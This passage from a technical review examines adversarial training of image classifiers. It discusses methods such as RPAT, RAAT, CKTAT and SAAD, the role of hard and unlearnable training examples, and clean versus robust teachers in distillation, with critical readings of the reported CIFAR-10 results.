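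The failures also include images that the model gets wrong without an attack. In Wang and Liu's main results, plain adversarial training misclassifies 17% of clean test images and 49% of test images attacked with 20-step PGD. About a third of the failures were therefore probably misclassified before the attack. These images count as failures even if their logits don't change, so their contribution to the result doesn't show where the attack pushes correct predictions.

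Low confidence doesn't explain everything. The network trained on clean images is presumably also less sure of the images it gets wrong, yet their logits changed more than those of the images it gets right. The two kinds of training do differ in some way, but Wang and Liu also changed the perturbation, from random noise to PGD. Testing the adversarially trained network under random noise would show how much of the reversal comes from the training method and how much from the perturbation.

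Even without normalisation, the result is useful in practice because it implies that a penalty on the raw change in logits would mostly affect images that the model already defends. It is much weaker evidence that the failures have small leads because the model learned them too well. If the model instead fits these images late and through details that don't generalise, as Lee and colleagues propose, it would also be unsure about similar test images.

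### Robust Perception

From this diagnosis Wang and Liu derive a second training goal, which they call Robust Perception. A model should change its internal response in proportion to the perturbation. If $x'$ is the attacked image, $\Delta = x' - x$ is the whole perturbation and $h$ is the model's response, then

$$\|h(x + \alpha\Delta) - h(x)\| = \alpha\,\|h(x') - h(x)\| \qquad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

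Their method, RPAT, adds a penalty to the usual loss. It takes a point $\tilde x = x + \alpha\Delta$ on the way to the attacked image and compares how fast the logits $z$ change before and after it:

$$L\big(f(x'), y\big) + \lambda\,\Big\|\frac{z(\tilde x) - z(x)}{\alpha} - \frac{z(x') - z(\tilde x)}{1-\alpha}\Big\|^2$$

They use the midpoint, $\alpha = 0.5$, and $\lambda = 1$. Suppose the attack lowers the correct class's logit from 4 to 2. If the logit is 3 at the midpoint, the two rates are both −2 and this class adds no penalty. If it is 3.8, nearly all the drop comes in the second half, so the rates are −0.4 and −3.6 and the squared difference is 10.24.

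The penalty makes the path from clean to attacked logits straight, but it doesn't constrain how far the logits move. If the attack doesn't change them at all, both rates are zero and so is the penalty. A perfectly consistent model therefore satisfies Robust Perception, even though Wang and Liu consider such consistency the problem. So does a model whose logits change steeply but at a constant rate. Their second theorem likewise bounds how much the model's steepness can vary within the budget, but not the steepness itself.

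RPAT also applies the penalty to every image, not just to hard ones. Wang and Liu explain that successes should meet the condition too, and that leaving them out isn't worth the computation. This is reasonable, but any improvement is then evidence for smoother models in general and doesn't test whether adversarial training overlearns hard examples.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. Consistency training, an earlier method by Tack and colleagues, makes two randomly cropped and flipped versions of an image, attacks both and penalises differences between the model's predictions on them.

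| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% | 56.6% | 25.0% |
| with RPAT | 83.2% | 48.0% | 58.2% | 24.9% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% | 55.4% | 24.5% |
| with RPAT | 80.0% | 47.5% | 57.5% | 25.1% |
| MART | 77.9% | 46.7% | 49.8% | 25.0% |
| with RPAT | 75.4% | 47.0% | 50.7% | 25.3% |
| Consistency training | 83.4% | 47.7% | 58.5% | 25.4% |
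| with RPAT | 84.1% | 49.0% | 60.3% | 26.3% |

In most comparisons, RPAT improves either clean or robust accuracy without a real loss in the other, unlike methods such as MMA. But the gains are about a point, and with MART on CIFAR-10, RPAT lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points while raising robust accuracy by 0.3. Replacing the squared difference in the penalty with other measures, including KL divergence, did not change the results significantly.

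Wang and Liu also added RPAT to ReBAT, a stronger baseline that averages the model's weights during training. In their 2025 paper, this raised clean accuracy from 82.1% to 82.6% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.7% to 51.0%. *Robust Alignment*, which they wrote with three others a year later, lists RPAT at 82.3% and 50.8% on the same kind of network. If both results are for the same version of RPAT, the improvement over ReBAT shrinks to 0.2 points in clean accuracy and 0.1 points under AutoAttack.

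A side experiment in the 2025 paper bears more directly on how much robustness to demand in training. ReBAT's optional setting, which raises the training budget to 10/255 after the first learning-rate cut, lowered clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 50.7% to 50.9%. With RPAT added, clean accuracy fell by 3.4 points for a similar gain in AutoAttack accuracy. Raising the budget above 8/255 clearly did more harm than good here, but the setting applies to every image, so the experiment can't show whether 8/255 is already too much for the hard ones.

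### Weaker attacks near the boundary

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues investigated that question by weakening the attack on only some images. They called an image a boundary example if the model classifies it correctly but misclassifies it under an attack with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with PGD but left misclassified images unperturbed, as in MMA. In further runs, they reduced the perturbation to 0.8/255 or zero on either the boundary examples or the non-boundary examples.

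Weakening the attack on boundary examples had almost no effect on robust accuracy, while weakening it on the other examples severely reduced robust accuracy. A suitable small perturbation on boundary examples also improved clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that fully perturbed boundary examples lack patterns that would help a model become robust on new images. They add that training on these examples would only create small, scattered robust regions and a needlessly complicated decision boundary.

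The contrast is less surprising because there are probably far fewer boundary examples than non-boundary ones. In their main CIFAR-10 results, plain adversarial training classifies 83% of clean test images correctly and about 50% under 100-step PGD. About 33% of the images therefore become misclassified at some perturbation size between 0 and 8/255. If their distances from the boundary were spread evenly over that range, only about 3% of all images would lie within 0.8/255 of it, and non-boundary examples would make up about 80%. Removing the full attack from 3% of the images should do little harm, whatever those images are like. A comparison with an equally small random group of non-boundary examples would show whether boundary examples contribute less than others.

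The result still counts against the strongest claims for GAIRAT and MAIL. If the images closest to the boundary were as critical as those claims imply, weakening the attack on even a few of them should have reduced robustness. Wang and colleagues also say that the weights of these images matter little, but this is a guess, because they varied only the perturbation.

Their experiment may also explain why MMA loses so much robustness. MMA reduces the budget for any image within 8/255 of the boundary, including one at 4/255. Wang and colleagues define such an image as a non-boundary example, and full perturbations turned out to be vital for that group.

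### How RAAT lowers the demand

The resulting method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), first attacks each image with a tenth of the budget. If the model still classifies the image correctly, RAAT trains on a full-strength attack. Otherwise, it trains on the weak one. RAAT repeats this check with the current model each time, so an image near the boundary can return to full-strength attacks once the model classifies it more securely. The same can happen in FAT, which uses many levels of attack instead of two.

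As written, the rule covers more than boundary examples. An image that the model already misclassifies will nearly always be misclassified under the weak attack too, so it also gets a tenth of the budget. In the test figures above, misclassified images outnumber boundary examples by about five to one, so most of the images to which RAAT gives the smaller budget are probably ones the model already gets wrong. Reducing the budget for these images fits the general view that training demands too much of hard examples, but the boundary experiment doesn't support it, because misclassified images weren't perturbed in that experiment's baseline either.

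RAAT also adds a consistency term for images that the model classifies correctly without an attack. It makes two randomly altered versions of the image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, attacks each to get $x_1'$ and $x_2'$, and blends the results:

$$\lambda\, \text{JS}\Big(f\big(\beta x_1' + (1-\beta)x_2'\big)\,\Big\|\,\beta f(x_1) + (1-\beta) f(x_2)\Big)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL, and $\beta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the first version and 0.7 on the second, and $\beta$ is 0.3, the target for the blended attacked image is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76.

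Wang and colleagues want this term to make the model's responses follow the perturbation, as in Robust Perception but in every layer, but it isn't obvious that it does. When $\beta$ is 1, the term requires the same prediction on the attacked image as on the clean one, which is the ordinary consistency demand they criticise. Their theorem about the term doesn't show whether it works as intended, because the theorem holds in the limit where the perturbation budget shrinks to zero.

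On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, RAAT reached 83.7% clean accuracy and 47.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% for plain adversarial training. Results varied by about 0.3 points between runs. The gain was larger under the C&W attack, from 48.5% to 51.1%. On a wide residual network, RAAT kept the clean accuracy of plain training, 87.5%, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.0% to 51.8%. TRADES was equally robust on that network but two points less accurate on clean images. Adding RAAT's changes to ReBAT raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 points.

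Wang and colleagues report that the weaker attack and the consistency term each improved both clean and robust accuracy when used alone. But RPAT attacks every image at full strength and still matches RAAT's robustness on CIFAR-10, reaching 48.0% under AutoAttack from the same baseline. A gain of this size therefore does not require demanding less robustness on hard images. The lower demand may explain RAAT's extra half-point of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, RAAT is also slightly ahead under AutoAttack, with 25.7% to RPAT's 24.9%.

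## The view that adversarial training misses features a teacher can supply

AET uses standard training only at the start. Other researchers use a second model as a teacher throughout training. In distillation, a student model learns to match the teacher's output probabilities, often in place of the labels. The case for using a teacher on hard examples depends on these images having useful features to learn, but Lee and colleagues assume they have no robust features.

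### Examples that show only one feature

The idea comes from a theory of standard training. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li propose an explanation for why several independently trained networks are more accurate together than one alone, and why a single network can gain much of that advantage by matching their outputs. They argue that image data have a "multi-view" structure, in which more than one feature identifies each class. A car, for example, might be recognisable by its wheels or its windows.

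Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, use a simple version with two features per class. In each class, 60% of the images have both features, 20% have only the first and 20% have only the second. Images with only one feature are single-view examples.

A network first learns one of a class's two features. That feature is enough to classify 80% of the class, so few images are left for learning the other. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) says that the network then memorises the remaining images, which are 10% of the class in its version of the theory, without learning any new feature. Independently trained networks may learn different features first, so a group of them can cover both. A student trained to match the group's outputs must learn more than one feature.

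### Small weights that an attack can add up

Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Feature Purification*, attribute adversarial examples to "dense mixtures" that build up in a network's weights during training. In their model, an image is a combination of a few features out of a very large number. After standard training, the weights of a neuron that detects feature $j$ look like this:

$$w = \Theta(1)\,M_j + \sum_{j'\neq j} \Theta\!\left(\tfrac{k}{d}\right) M_{j'}$$

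$M_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $\Theta(1)$ is a weight of constant order. The sum is the dense mixture, which gives every other feature a tiny weight of order $k/d$, where $k$ is much smaller than the number of dimensions $d$.

Suppose there are 10,000 other features, all at right angles to one another, and each has a weight of 0.01 in the neuron. An image of length 1 made up equally of ten of them changes the neuron's response by only 0.03, while a perturbation of length 1 spread equally over all 10,000 changes it by 1. The mixture therefore has little effect on ordinary images, but an attacker can make all the tiny weights act together. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, adversarial training removes these mixtures, among other effects, and they call this removal feature purification.

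### When a second feature raises the robust error

Zhou and Pei combine the two theories. They assume that an adversarially trained model has already learned and largely purified the first feature of a class. They then ask whether learning the second feature would lower the model's robust training error.

A learned feature adds 1 to the score of the correct class if the image shows it. An attack on that feature adds $a = kS$ to the score of one wrong class. Here $S$ is the size of the dense mixture before purification, and $k$, now a number between 0 and 1, is how much of it the attack can still use. The error on an image is 1 minus the probability of the correct class. If $\mu$ is the share of single-view examples, learning the second feature changes the average error by

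$$\Delta R = (1-\mu)\big[\sigma(1-a_1) - \sigma(2-a_1-a_2)\big] - \frac{\mu}{2}\,\sigma(1-a_2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first term is the effect on images that show both features, and the second is the gain on images that show only the new one.

Their example uses $\mu = 0.4$, $S = 3$, $k_1 = 0.3$ for the purified feature and $k_2 = 0.8$ for the new one, so $a_1 = 0.9$ and $a_2 = 2.4$. The table shows the probability of the correct class under attack. Its last column covers the case where the second feature is as pure as the first.

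| Images in the class | Before the second feature | After, with $k_2 = 0.8$ | After, with $k_2 = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features (60%) | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| First feature only (20%) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Second feature only (20%) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Average error | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

At first, learning the second feature raises the average error by about 0.15, because it gives the attacker a new weakness to exploit on the 60% of images that the model was classifying fairly well. (The paper's calculation uses an exponent of 2.9 where the terms add up to 3.3, which understates the rise but doesn't change its sign.) Once purified, the same feature lowers the error by 0.12. The break-even point is at $k_2 \approx 0.5$, but a model can only purify a feature by training on it, so it may never reach that point. In standard training there is no attack, and learning the second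 feature always lowers the error.

This plausibly explains why single-view examples stay unlearned, but it shows only that a barrier can exist early in training. The calculation compares the error before and after the model has fully learned the feature, while gradient descent gets there in many small steps and can purify the feature along the way.

The size of the barrier also depends on a convention. Zhou and Pei give an image a probability of 0 if the model hasn't learned any of its features, but a two-class model with no evidence would give 0.5. If they had used 0.5, an unpurified first feature would raise the error too, and the model would never learn anything. A ten-class model with no evidence gives 0.1, which is closer to 0. If the eight other classes are included with a score of zero, the second feature still raises the error, but by only 0.01.

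A more serious problem is that a single clean teacher (a model trained without attacks) might lack the same features as its student. Zhou and Pei conclude that a clean model has very probably learned both features, but their calculation leaves out memorisation. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, a single network in standard training tends to learn one feature and memorise the rest, which is why they need several networks to explain the gain.

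### Clean guidance in CKTAT

Zhou and Pei's method, CKTAT, uses the clean model in two ways. The student starts from the clean model's weights, and during adversarial training it learns from the clean model's outputs instead of the labels:

$$\text{KL}\big(T^{\tau}(x),\, S(x')\big) + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(S(x),\, S(x')\big)$$

$T$ is the clean teacher, $S$ the student and $x'$ the attacked image. The first term trains the student's prediction on the attacked image to match the teacher's prediction on the clean image. The second is a consistency term like the one in TRADES.

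The temperature $\tau$ makes the teacher's predictions less confident by dividing its logits before they become probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives a cat image a logit of 10 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 0 for the other eight classes. At a temperature of 1, the target for "cat" is 0.99. At 5, the setting Zhou and Pei chose, it is 0.41, with 0.15 for "dog" and 0.055 for each of the others. The order of the classes stays the same, but the student is no longer trained to predict "cat" with near certainty when the image is attacked.

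They tested each component on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full method ($\tau = 5$, $\beta = 6$) | 83.5% | 56.8% |
| Without starting from the clean model | 82.5% | 55.7% |
| Without the teacher's targets | 82.2% | 55.3% |
| With unsoftened targets ($\tau = 1$) | 81.6% | 53.4% |
| Without the consistency term | 86.5% | 54.2% |

Starting from clean weights adds about a point to both clean and robust accuracy, while the consistency term trades one for the other, as usual. The most informative result is that using the clean teacher's unsoftened predictions (fourth row) gave worse results than having no teacher term (third row), so much of the benefit must come from the softening. Label smoothing also softens targets, so replacing the teacher's predictions with smoothed labels and changing nothing else would show how much the teacher itself adds, but the ablations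 don't include that run. It is also unclear how the model in the third row learned its classes, since the remaining consistency term doesn't use the labels.

The next table gives the main CIFAR-10 results. LBGAT and LTD are earlier methods that also use a clean teacher.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.9% | 51.7% | 43.8% |
| TRADES | 82.4% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
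| MART | 83.1% | 55.4% | 48.1% |
| HAT | 82.5% | 56.0% | 50.1% |
| LBGAT | 78.9% | 49.6% | 42.7% |
| LTD, starting from a clean model | 81.2% | 54.3% | 50.6% |
| CKTAT, $\beta = 0$ | 86.5% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| CKTAT, $\beta = 6$ | 83.5% | 56.8% | 51.9% |

Soft targets keep logits small, which can make PGD overestimate robustness, but that doesn't seem to have happened here. CKTAT's accuracy is 4.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, a slightly smaller drop than for TRADES and three points smaller than for plain training.

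CKTAT's eight-point lead over plain training would shrink to four or five points against the stronger ResNet-18 baselines of Wang and Liu and of Dong and colleagues. Its lead over LTD, the most closely related method, is 1.3 points under AutoAttack and 2.3 points in clean accuracy. LTD uses the teacher's softened prediction as the student's target for the clean image, whereas CKTAT uses it for the attacked image. Zhou and Pei don't report how much results vary between runs.

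### Clean teachers and robust teachers

Researchers disagreed about clean teachers long before CKTAT. LBGAT trains a clean model and an adversarial model side by side so that the adversarial model can inherit the clean model's decision boundary. LTD replaces one-hot labels with a clean model's softened predictions, on the premise that one-hot labels hinder learning. The ARD, IAD and RSLAD papers treat a clean model's predictions as harmful labels and use a large adversarially trained teacher instead.

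Zhou and Pei suggest that both sides are right, for students of different sizes. They gave all five methods a clean teacher and trained a wide residual network and the much smaller ResNet-18. Their figures for CIFAR-10 are:

| Method, with a clean teacher | Wide network, clean | Wide network, PGD | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training (no teacher) | 86.8% | 56.8% | 83.9% | 51.7% |
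| ARD | 88.8% | 58.2% | 80.1% | 48.6% |
| IAD | 87.7% | 60.7% | 79.8% | 49.7% |
| RSLAD | 87.9% | 60.5% | 86.9% | 46.0% |
| LTD | 84.4% | 58.8% | 80.9% | 50.8% |
| LBGAT | 88.7% | 59.6% | 77.9% | 45.8% |

They describe this as both accuracies rising on the wide network and falling on ResNet-18. Eight of the ten cases fit that description. The two exceptions are LTD on the wide network, which gains two points under PGD but loses 2.4 in clean accuracy, and RSLAD on ResNet-18, which gains three points in clean accuracy but loses almost six under PGD. Robust accuracy follows the claimed pattern in all ten cases, so network size clearly matters for robustness.

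Zhou and Pei conclude that a clean model's predictions are good targets but too difficult for a small student, which is why CKTAT softens them. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the table, because it comes only from PGD. They also describe the clean teachers as differing in capacity, so the student's size may not be the only thing that changed. The LBGAT baseline is also inconsistent, scoring 45.8% under PGD on ResNet-18 in this comparison but 49.6% in their main results, while plain training has identical figures in both. That difference of nearly four points is larger than several of the effects in the table.

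Robust teachers can improve a small student further. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025), the best ResNet-18 students reached 53.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.6 points above CKTAT. This approach requires a large robust model to start with, and the best teacher in the comparison was a wide network trained with LTD, which itself uses a clean model's softened predictions.

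### Strong teachers with weak students

A more robust teacher often doesn't produce a more robust student. The RSLAD paper reported that students stop improving, and then get worse, as the teacher becomes stronger. It called this robust saturation and attributed it to the growing gap in capacity between teacher and student.

Lee and Chung tested 15 publicly available robust models as teachers, using six distillation methods and ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. The most robust teacher scored 73.7% under AutoAttack, but its students averaged 43.2%, less than the 46.5% of a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher. Capacity doesn't explain the pattern well. Two of the teachers share an architecture and parameter count, yet one's students averaged 42.1% and the other's 48.1%.

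The bad teachers were all confident. When the student's attacks changed an image, they still gave nearly all their probability to one class, usually the right one. The table covers four teachers, each named after the first author of the paper that introduced it. Entropy measures how evenly a teacher spreads its probability, from 0 for complete certainty to 2.30 for an even spread over ten classes. These entropies come from a later paper by Lee and Chung and are averages over images that are especially hard for ResNet-18 students.

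| Teacher | Teacher under AutoAttack | Teacher's entropy on hard images | Student under AutoAttack | Student's fall from best to last epoch, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen (trained with LTD) | 56.9% | 1.91 | 52.2% | 0.2 points |
| Rebuffi | 64.2% | 1.58 | 50.9% | 0.2 points |
| Bartoldson | 73.7% | 0.87 | 44.1% | 5.4 points |
| Gowal | 63.4% | 0.20 | 41.1% | 7.0 points |

The students of the two confident teachers show robust overfitting, while the students of the other two teachers show hardly any. A confident teacher's output is close to a one-hot label, so its students end up much like models trained on labels alone.

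Lee and Chung connect confidence to overfitting through adversarial variance, which measures how much a student's predictions under attack depend on the particular images it trained on:

$$\text{variance} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\bar y \,\|\, \hat y)\big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is one student's prediction on an attacked test image, and $\bar y$ is the geometric mean of the predictions of students trained on different data, rescaled to sum to 1. If one student gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 0.75 and 0.25 and the variance is 0.11. Lee and Chung estimated the variance by splitting the training set into random halves, training a student on each, and repeating this with a second split. The variance was 0.006 for students of the Chen teacher and 0.306 for students of the Gowal teacher.

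Teachers differ in many ways besides confidence, so a correlation across four of them isn't strong evidence. Lee and Chung provide better evidence in a second experiment, where they mixed the true label into the Rebuffi teacher's outputs in growing proportions. The teacher stayed the same and only its targets became sharper, but the students' variance rose at every step, and robust overfitting tended to rise with it.

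### Weighting images by the teacher's uncertainty

Lee and Chung trace the overconfidence to attacks that work on the student but not on the teacher. They call an image transferable if an attack designed for the student moves the teacher's prediction closer to its prediction under a direct attack than to its prediction on the clean image. Suppose a teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 on a clean image and 0.5 when attacked directly. If the attack designed for the student lowers it to 0.6, the image is transferable. About 98% of training images were transferable with the Chen teacher, but only 20% with the Bartoldson teacher and 15% with the Gowal teacher.

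Checking this for every image would mean attacking the teacher as well, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Lee and Chung's method, SAAD, instead uses the teacher's entropy on the student's attacked image and multiplies the image's distillation loss by it. A teacher that assigns probability 0.99 to one of ten classes and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.08. If it assigns that class 0.5, the entropy is 1.79, so the image gets 23 times the weight. Lee and Chung also prove a lower bound that links entropy to transferability, but they acknowledge that the bound can be useless for overconfident teachers, which are the ones SAAD is meant to help with, and they present the weighting as a heuristic.

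SAAD gives the most weight to images that are hard for the teacher. This resembles GAIRAT, but SAAD's targets for those images are soft, so the student can fit them without making confident predictions. SAAD gives less weight to images on which the teacher is confident, whether or not they are easy for the student.

With the Bartoldson teacher, SAAD raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.9% to 50.3%, compared with the same distillation method without the weights. Clean accuracy fell by half a point. In a separate comparison, the drop in PGD accuracy late in training shrank from 5.4 points to 0.9. SAAD also gained 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. These are averages over three runs. Weak gradients are unlikely to explain the gains, because with the Gowal teacher SAAD also gained almost six points under RayS, an attack that doesn't use gradients.

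Choosing a better teacher helps more than weighting does. The same distillation method reached 53.5% with the Chen teacher and no weights. With a similar LTD-trained teacher, SAAD added only 0.1 points, so the weighting mostly compensates for a badly matched teacher.

### Images that no student learns

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) look for the cause of the overfitting in particular training images. They trained 60 models of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using plain adversarial training, TRADES and distillation from four teachers, with ten random seeds each. They tested every model at its best epoch, before robust overfitting set in. The images that all 60 models misclassified under 10-step PGD make up what they call the robustly unlearnable set.

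The set contains 5,217 of the 50,000 training images for ResNet-18, 8,979 for the smaller MobileNet-V2, and 1,697 for a wide residual network with 28 layers. (The paper also gives 1,559 for a 34-layer version, but it lists the same counts for that network on CIFAR-100, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.) The set also depends on the attack budget. For ResNet-18, it shrinks to 642 images at 4/255 and 38 at 2/255.

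Lee and Chung use "unlearnable" to mean that the student can't learn an image through robust features and can only memorise it. A ResNet-18 can still fit these images later in training, and in a further test the model fitted them almost perfectly even with random labels.

In their theory, each training image has one patch containing either a learnable or an unlearnable feature, and the other patches are random noise. The student is a two-layer network constrained so that its weights never respond to the unlearnable feature. Both kinds of teacher are robust and confident on images with the learnable feature. A "bad" teacher is also confident on images with the unlearnable feature, because it can use that feature, while a "good" teacher can't and assigns each class a probability of 0.5.

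The difference shows up in the gradient. If $z$ is the student's margin on an attacked image and $q$ is the probability that the teacher gives the correct class, the distillation loss has the slope

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \sigma(z) - q.$$

On an unlearnable image, the student starts with a margin near 0, so $\sigma(z)$ is about 0.5. With a good teacher, $q$ is also 0.5 and the slope is zero, so training on that image has almost no effect. With a bad teacher, $q$ is close to 1 and the slope is −0.5, the same as with a one-hot label. Training then pushes the student's margin up, which the student can achieve only by fitting the noise in that image.

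Lee and Chung prove that both students learn the learnable feature. On new images with that feature, the robust error is close to zero for the good teacher's student and at least about 50% for the bad teacher's student. Plain adversarial training gives the same poor result if there are even a handful of unlearnable images.

That last part shows how far the model is from real training, where thousands of such images lower robust accuracy by several points rather than eliminating it. The result also depends on the attacker being able to change only the informative patch during training. At test time it can change the noise patches too, and so exploit the noise that the student memorised. Lee and Chung regard the limited training attack as an idealised setting in which failure is more telling. But this limit could equally make failure more likely, because the student never trains against attacks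 on the memorised noise.

### How well the account fits real teachers

The experimental results move in the direction the theory predicts. Lee and Chung built training sets from learnable CIFAR-10 images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. Robust test accuracy fell as the share of unlearnable images grew, both for plain adversarial training and for students of the Gowal teacher. For students of the Chen teacher, it stayed stable. Their robust accuracy on the training set stayed below 100%, so they apparently did not fit many of the unlearnable images.

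Varying the attack budget gives a second test. At 8/255, students of the Chen teacher were 13.6 points more robust than those of the Gowal teacher. At 2/255, where the unlearnable set almost disappears, the difference was 0.7 points.

Lee and Chung also propose choosing a teacher by its average entropy under attack on the unlearnable images, which they identify with a single adversarially trained model. Across 19 public teachers, this entropy correlated with the student's robust accuracy at more than 0.9, whereas the teacher's own robustness did not predict it. But the comparison doesn't separate uncertainty about unlearnable images from uncertainty in general. LTD trains on softened targets, so the Chen teacher is probably less confident about easy images as well.

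Across five distillation methods, students of a high-entropy teacher averaged 55.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD at the end of training, while students of a low-entropy teacher averaged 42.5%. The low-entropy teacher's students had fallen 7.2 points from their best epoch, compared with only 0.5 for the high-entropy teacher's students. If those falls were measured under the same attack, early stopping would have reduced the gap from 12.5 points to 5.8. Memorisation late in training can then account for roughly half of the difference, and something else must explain the gap that already exists at the best epoch.

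One teacher in the 2025 comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that students can't represent the teacher's features. It is a ResNet-18, the same architecture as its students, and reaches 55.5% under AutoAttack. Its students averaged only 45.4%, a point below TRADES. A ResNet-18 can evidently represent whatever features this teacher uses, so the students must have failed to learn them for another reason, such as differences in the training data or method. Lee and Chung's self-distillation results support the same conclusion. Using an overfitted ResNet-18 from the last epoch as the teacher made overfitting worse in a new ResNet-18, while using the checkpoint from the best epoch of the same run reduced it.

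These results fit the finding about overconfidence better than the explanation based on capacity. They also leave less for the teacher to supply than Zhou and Pei suggest. On unlearnable images under attack, the Chen teacher's entropy is 1.91, about the same as an even choice between six or seven classes. Such a target may still carry some information about which classes are likely, but mostly it frees the student from having to fit the image, much as DPLS does without a teacher. Zhou and Pei's direct evidence that clean guidance adds features is a visualisation in which CKTAT shows more of them than TRADES or plain training, but it doesn't establish whether those features come from single-view examples.

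## Does fitting hard examples help or harm robustness?

If a good teacher helps mainly because the student no longer has to fit certain images, removing those images from training should help too. Researchers have tested this by removing hard images, by training only on hard images, and by giving hard images random labels to see what the true labels contribute. Most of these experiments suggest that fitting hard examples lowers robust accuracy, although the drop is small if training stops at the best epoch. One experiment seems to show the opposite, that images with a low loss reduce robust accuracy.

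### Training on easy or hard images alone

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models for 200 epochs on the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the hardest 10,000 or a random 10,000, and tested each model on the whole test set. With PGD training, robust overfitting appeared on the random images but not on the easiest ones. On the hardest images, training failed and the overfitting was worse. The researchers ruled out poor optimisation as the cause of the failure and found the same pattern on other datasets and with other budgets.

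Models trained on the hardest images still reached reasonable test accuracy when training used no attack or a weak, one-step attack. Lee and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with the perturbation budget, using a wide residual network and the 10,000 easiest or hardest images by 0-1 loss. They measured robust accuracy under the A³ attack.

| Training budget | Easy images, clean | Easy images, A³ | Hard images, clean | Hard images, A³ |
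|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 78.5% | – | 77.6% | – |
| 2/255 | 75.7% | 62.0% | 45.5% | 22.5% |
| 4/255 | 69.7% | 51.5% | 32.2% | 9.0% |
| 8/255 | 61.6% | 39.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

In standard training, the two sets are almost equally useful, so most of the hard images can't be mislabelled or meaningless. At 8/255, the model trained on hard images scores below 10% under attack, which is worse than always giving the same answer. Class imbalance in the hard set is unlikely to be the main reason, because Liu and colleagues balanced the classes and still saw training fail.

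Neither experiment shows what hard images do in an ordinary training set. A model trained only on unusual trucks may not learn to recognise typical ones, even if the unusual trucks would have been useful alongside typical ones. Hard images did help Liu and colleagues' models when they were added to easier images and training was stopped early.

Ramesh and colleagues' EasyCore method trains only on images with a low average input-gradient norm. They report that it gives higher robust accuracy than other ways of choosing a subset, in both standard and adversarial training. This is good evidence for choosing easy images when the training set has to shrink, but it isn't a reason to shrink a training set that fits the available computing time.

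### Removing hard images from the full dataset

Lee and colleagues come closer to the practical question by removing 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and training on the other 40,000:

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | A³ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.7% | 53.4% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the data raises robust accuracy by 1.6 points, even though less data usually makes a model less robust. Removing the easiest fifth lowers it by 2.1 points. The second result suggests a problem with GAIRAT, which gives almost no weight to images that the model already classifies robustly.

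Removing hard images improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points. In the same experiments, switching from PGD training to TRADES raised accuracy under A³ by 2.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points. Removing hard images is therefore a poor way to improve robustness, and some of its effect may be the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

They also removed only the hardest 10% of images from each of four datasets. The table shows how this changed robust accuracy, in percentage points, at a budget of 8/255.

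| Dataset | PGD training, under PGD | PGD training, under A³ | TRADES, under A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.3 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| SVHN | +2.6 | +5.7 | +0.3 |
| STL-10 | −1.2 | 0.0 | +1.8 |

Removing hard examples never hurts under the stronger attack, but most of the gains are below one point and the results include no measure of variation between runs. With PGD training, three of the four datasets show a small loss under the PGD attack. The large gain on SVHN almost disappears with TRADES.

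The benefit of removing hard examples also depends on the perturbation budget and on how many images are removed. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, removing the hardest 10% raised accuracy under A³ by 0.7 points for PGD training but lowered it by 0.2 for TRADES. At 2/255, it lowered accuracy for both, by 0.3 and 0.6 points respectively. At 8/255, robust accuracy rose until Lee and colleagues had removed about 20% of the training set, then began to fall. Some images beyond that point must therefore be worth keeping, but the difficulty score does not indicate where they begin.

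### Removal before and after the damage

In these pruning experiments, the model trains on every image for 90 epochs. The hard images are then removed, ten epochs before the learning-rate cut. By that time the model may have already learned whatever was useful in them, so the gains show that fitting hard images late in training is harmful, but not that the images were useless from the start.

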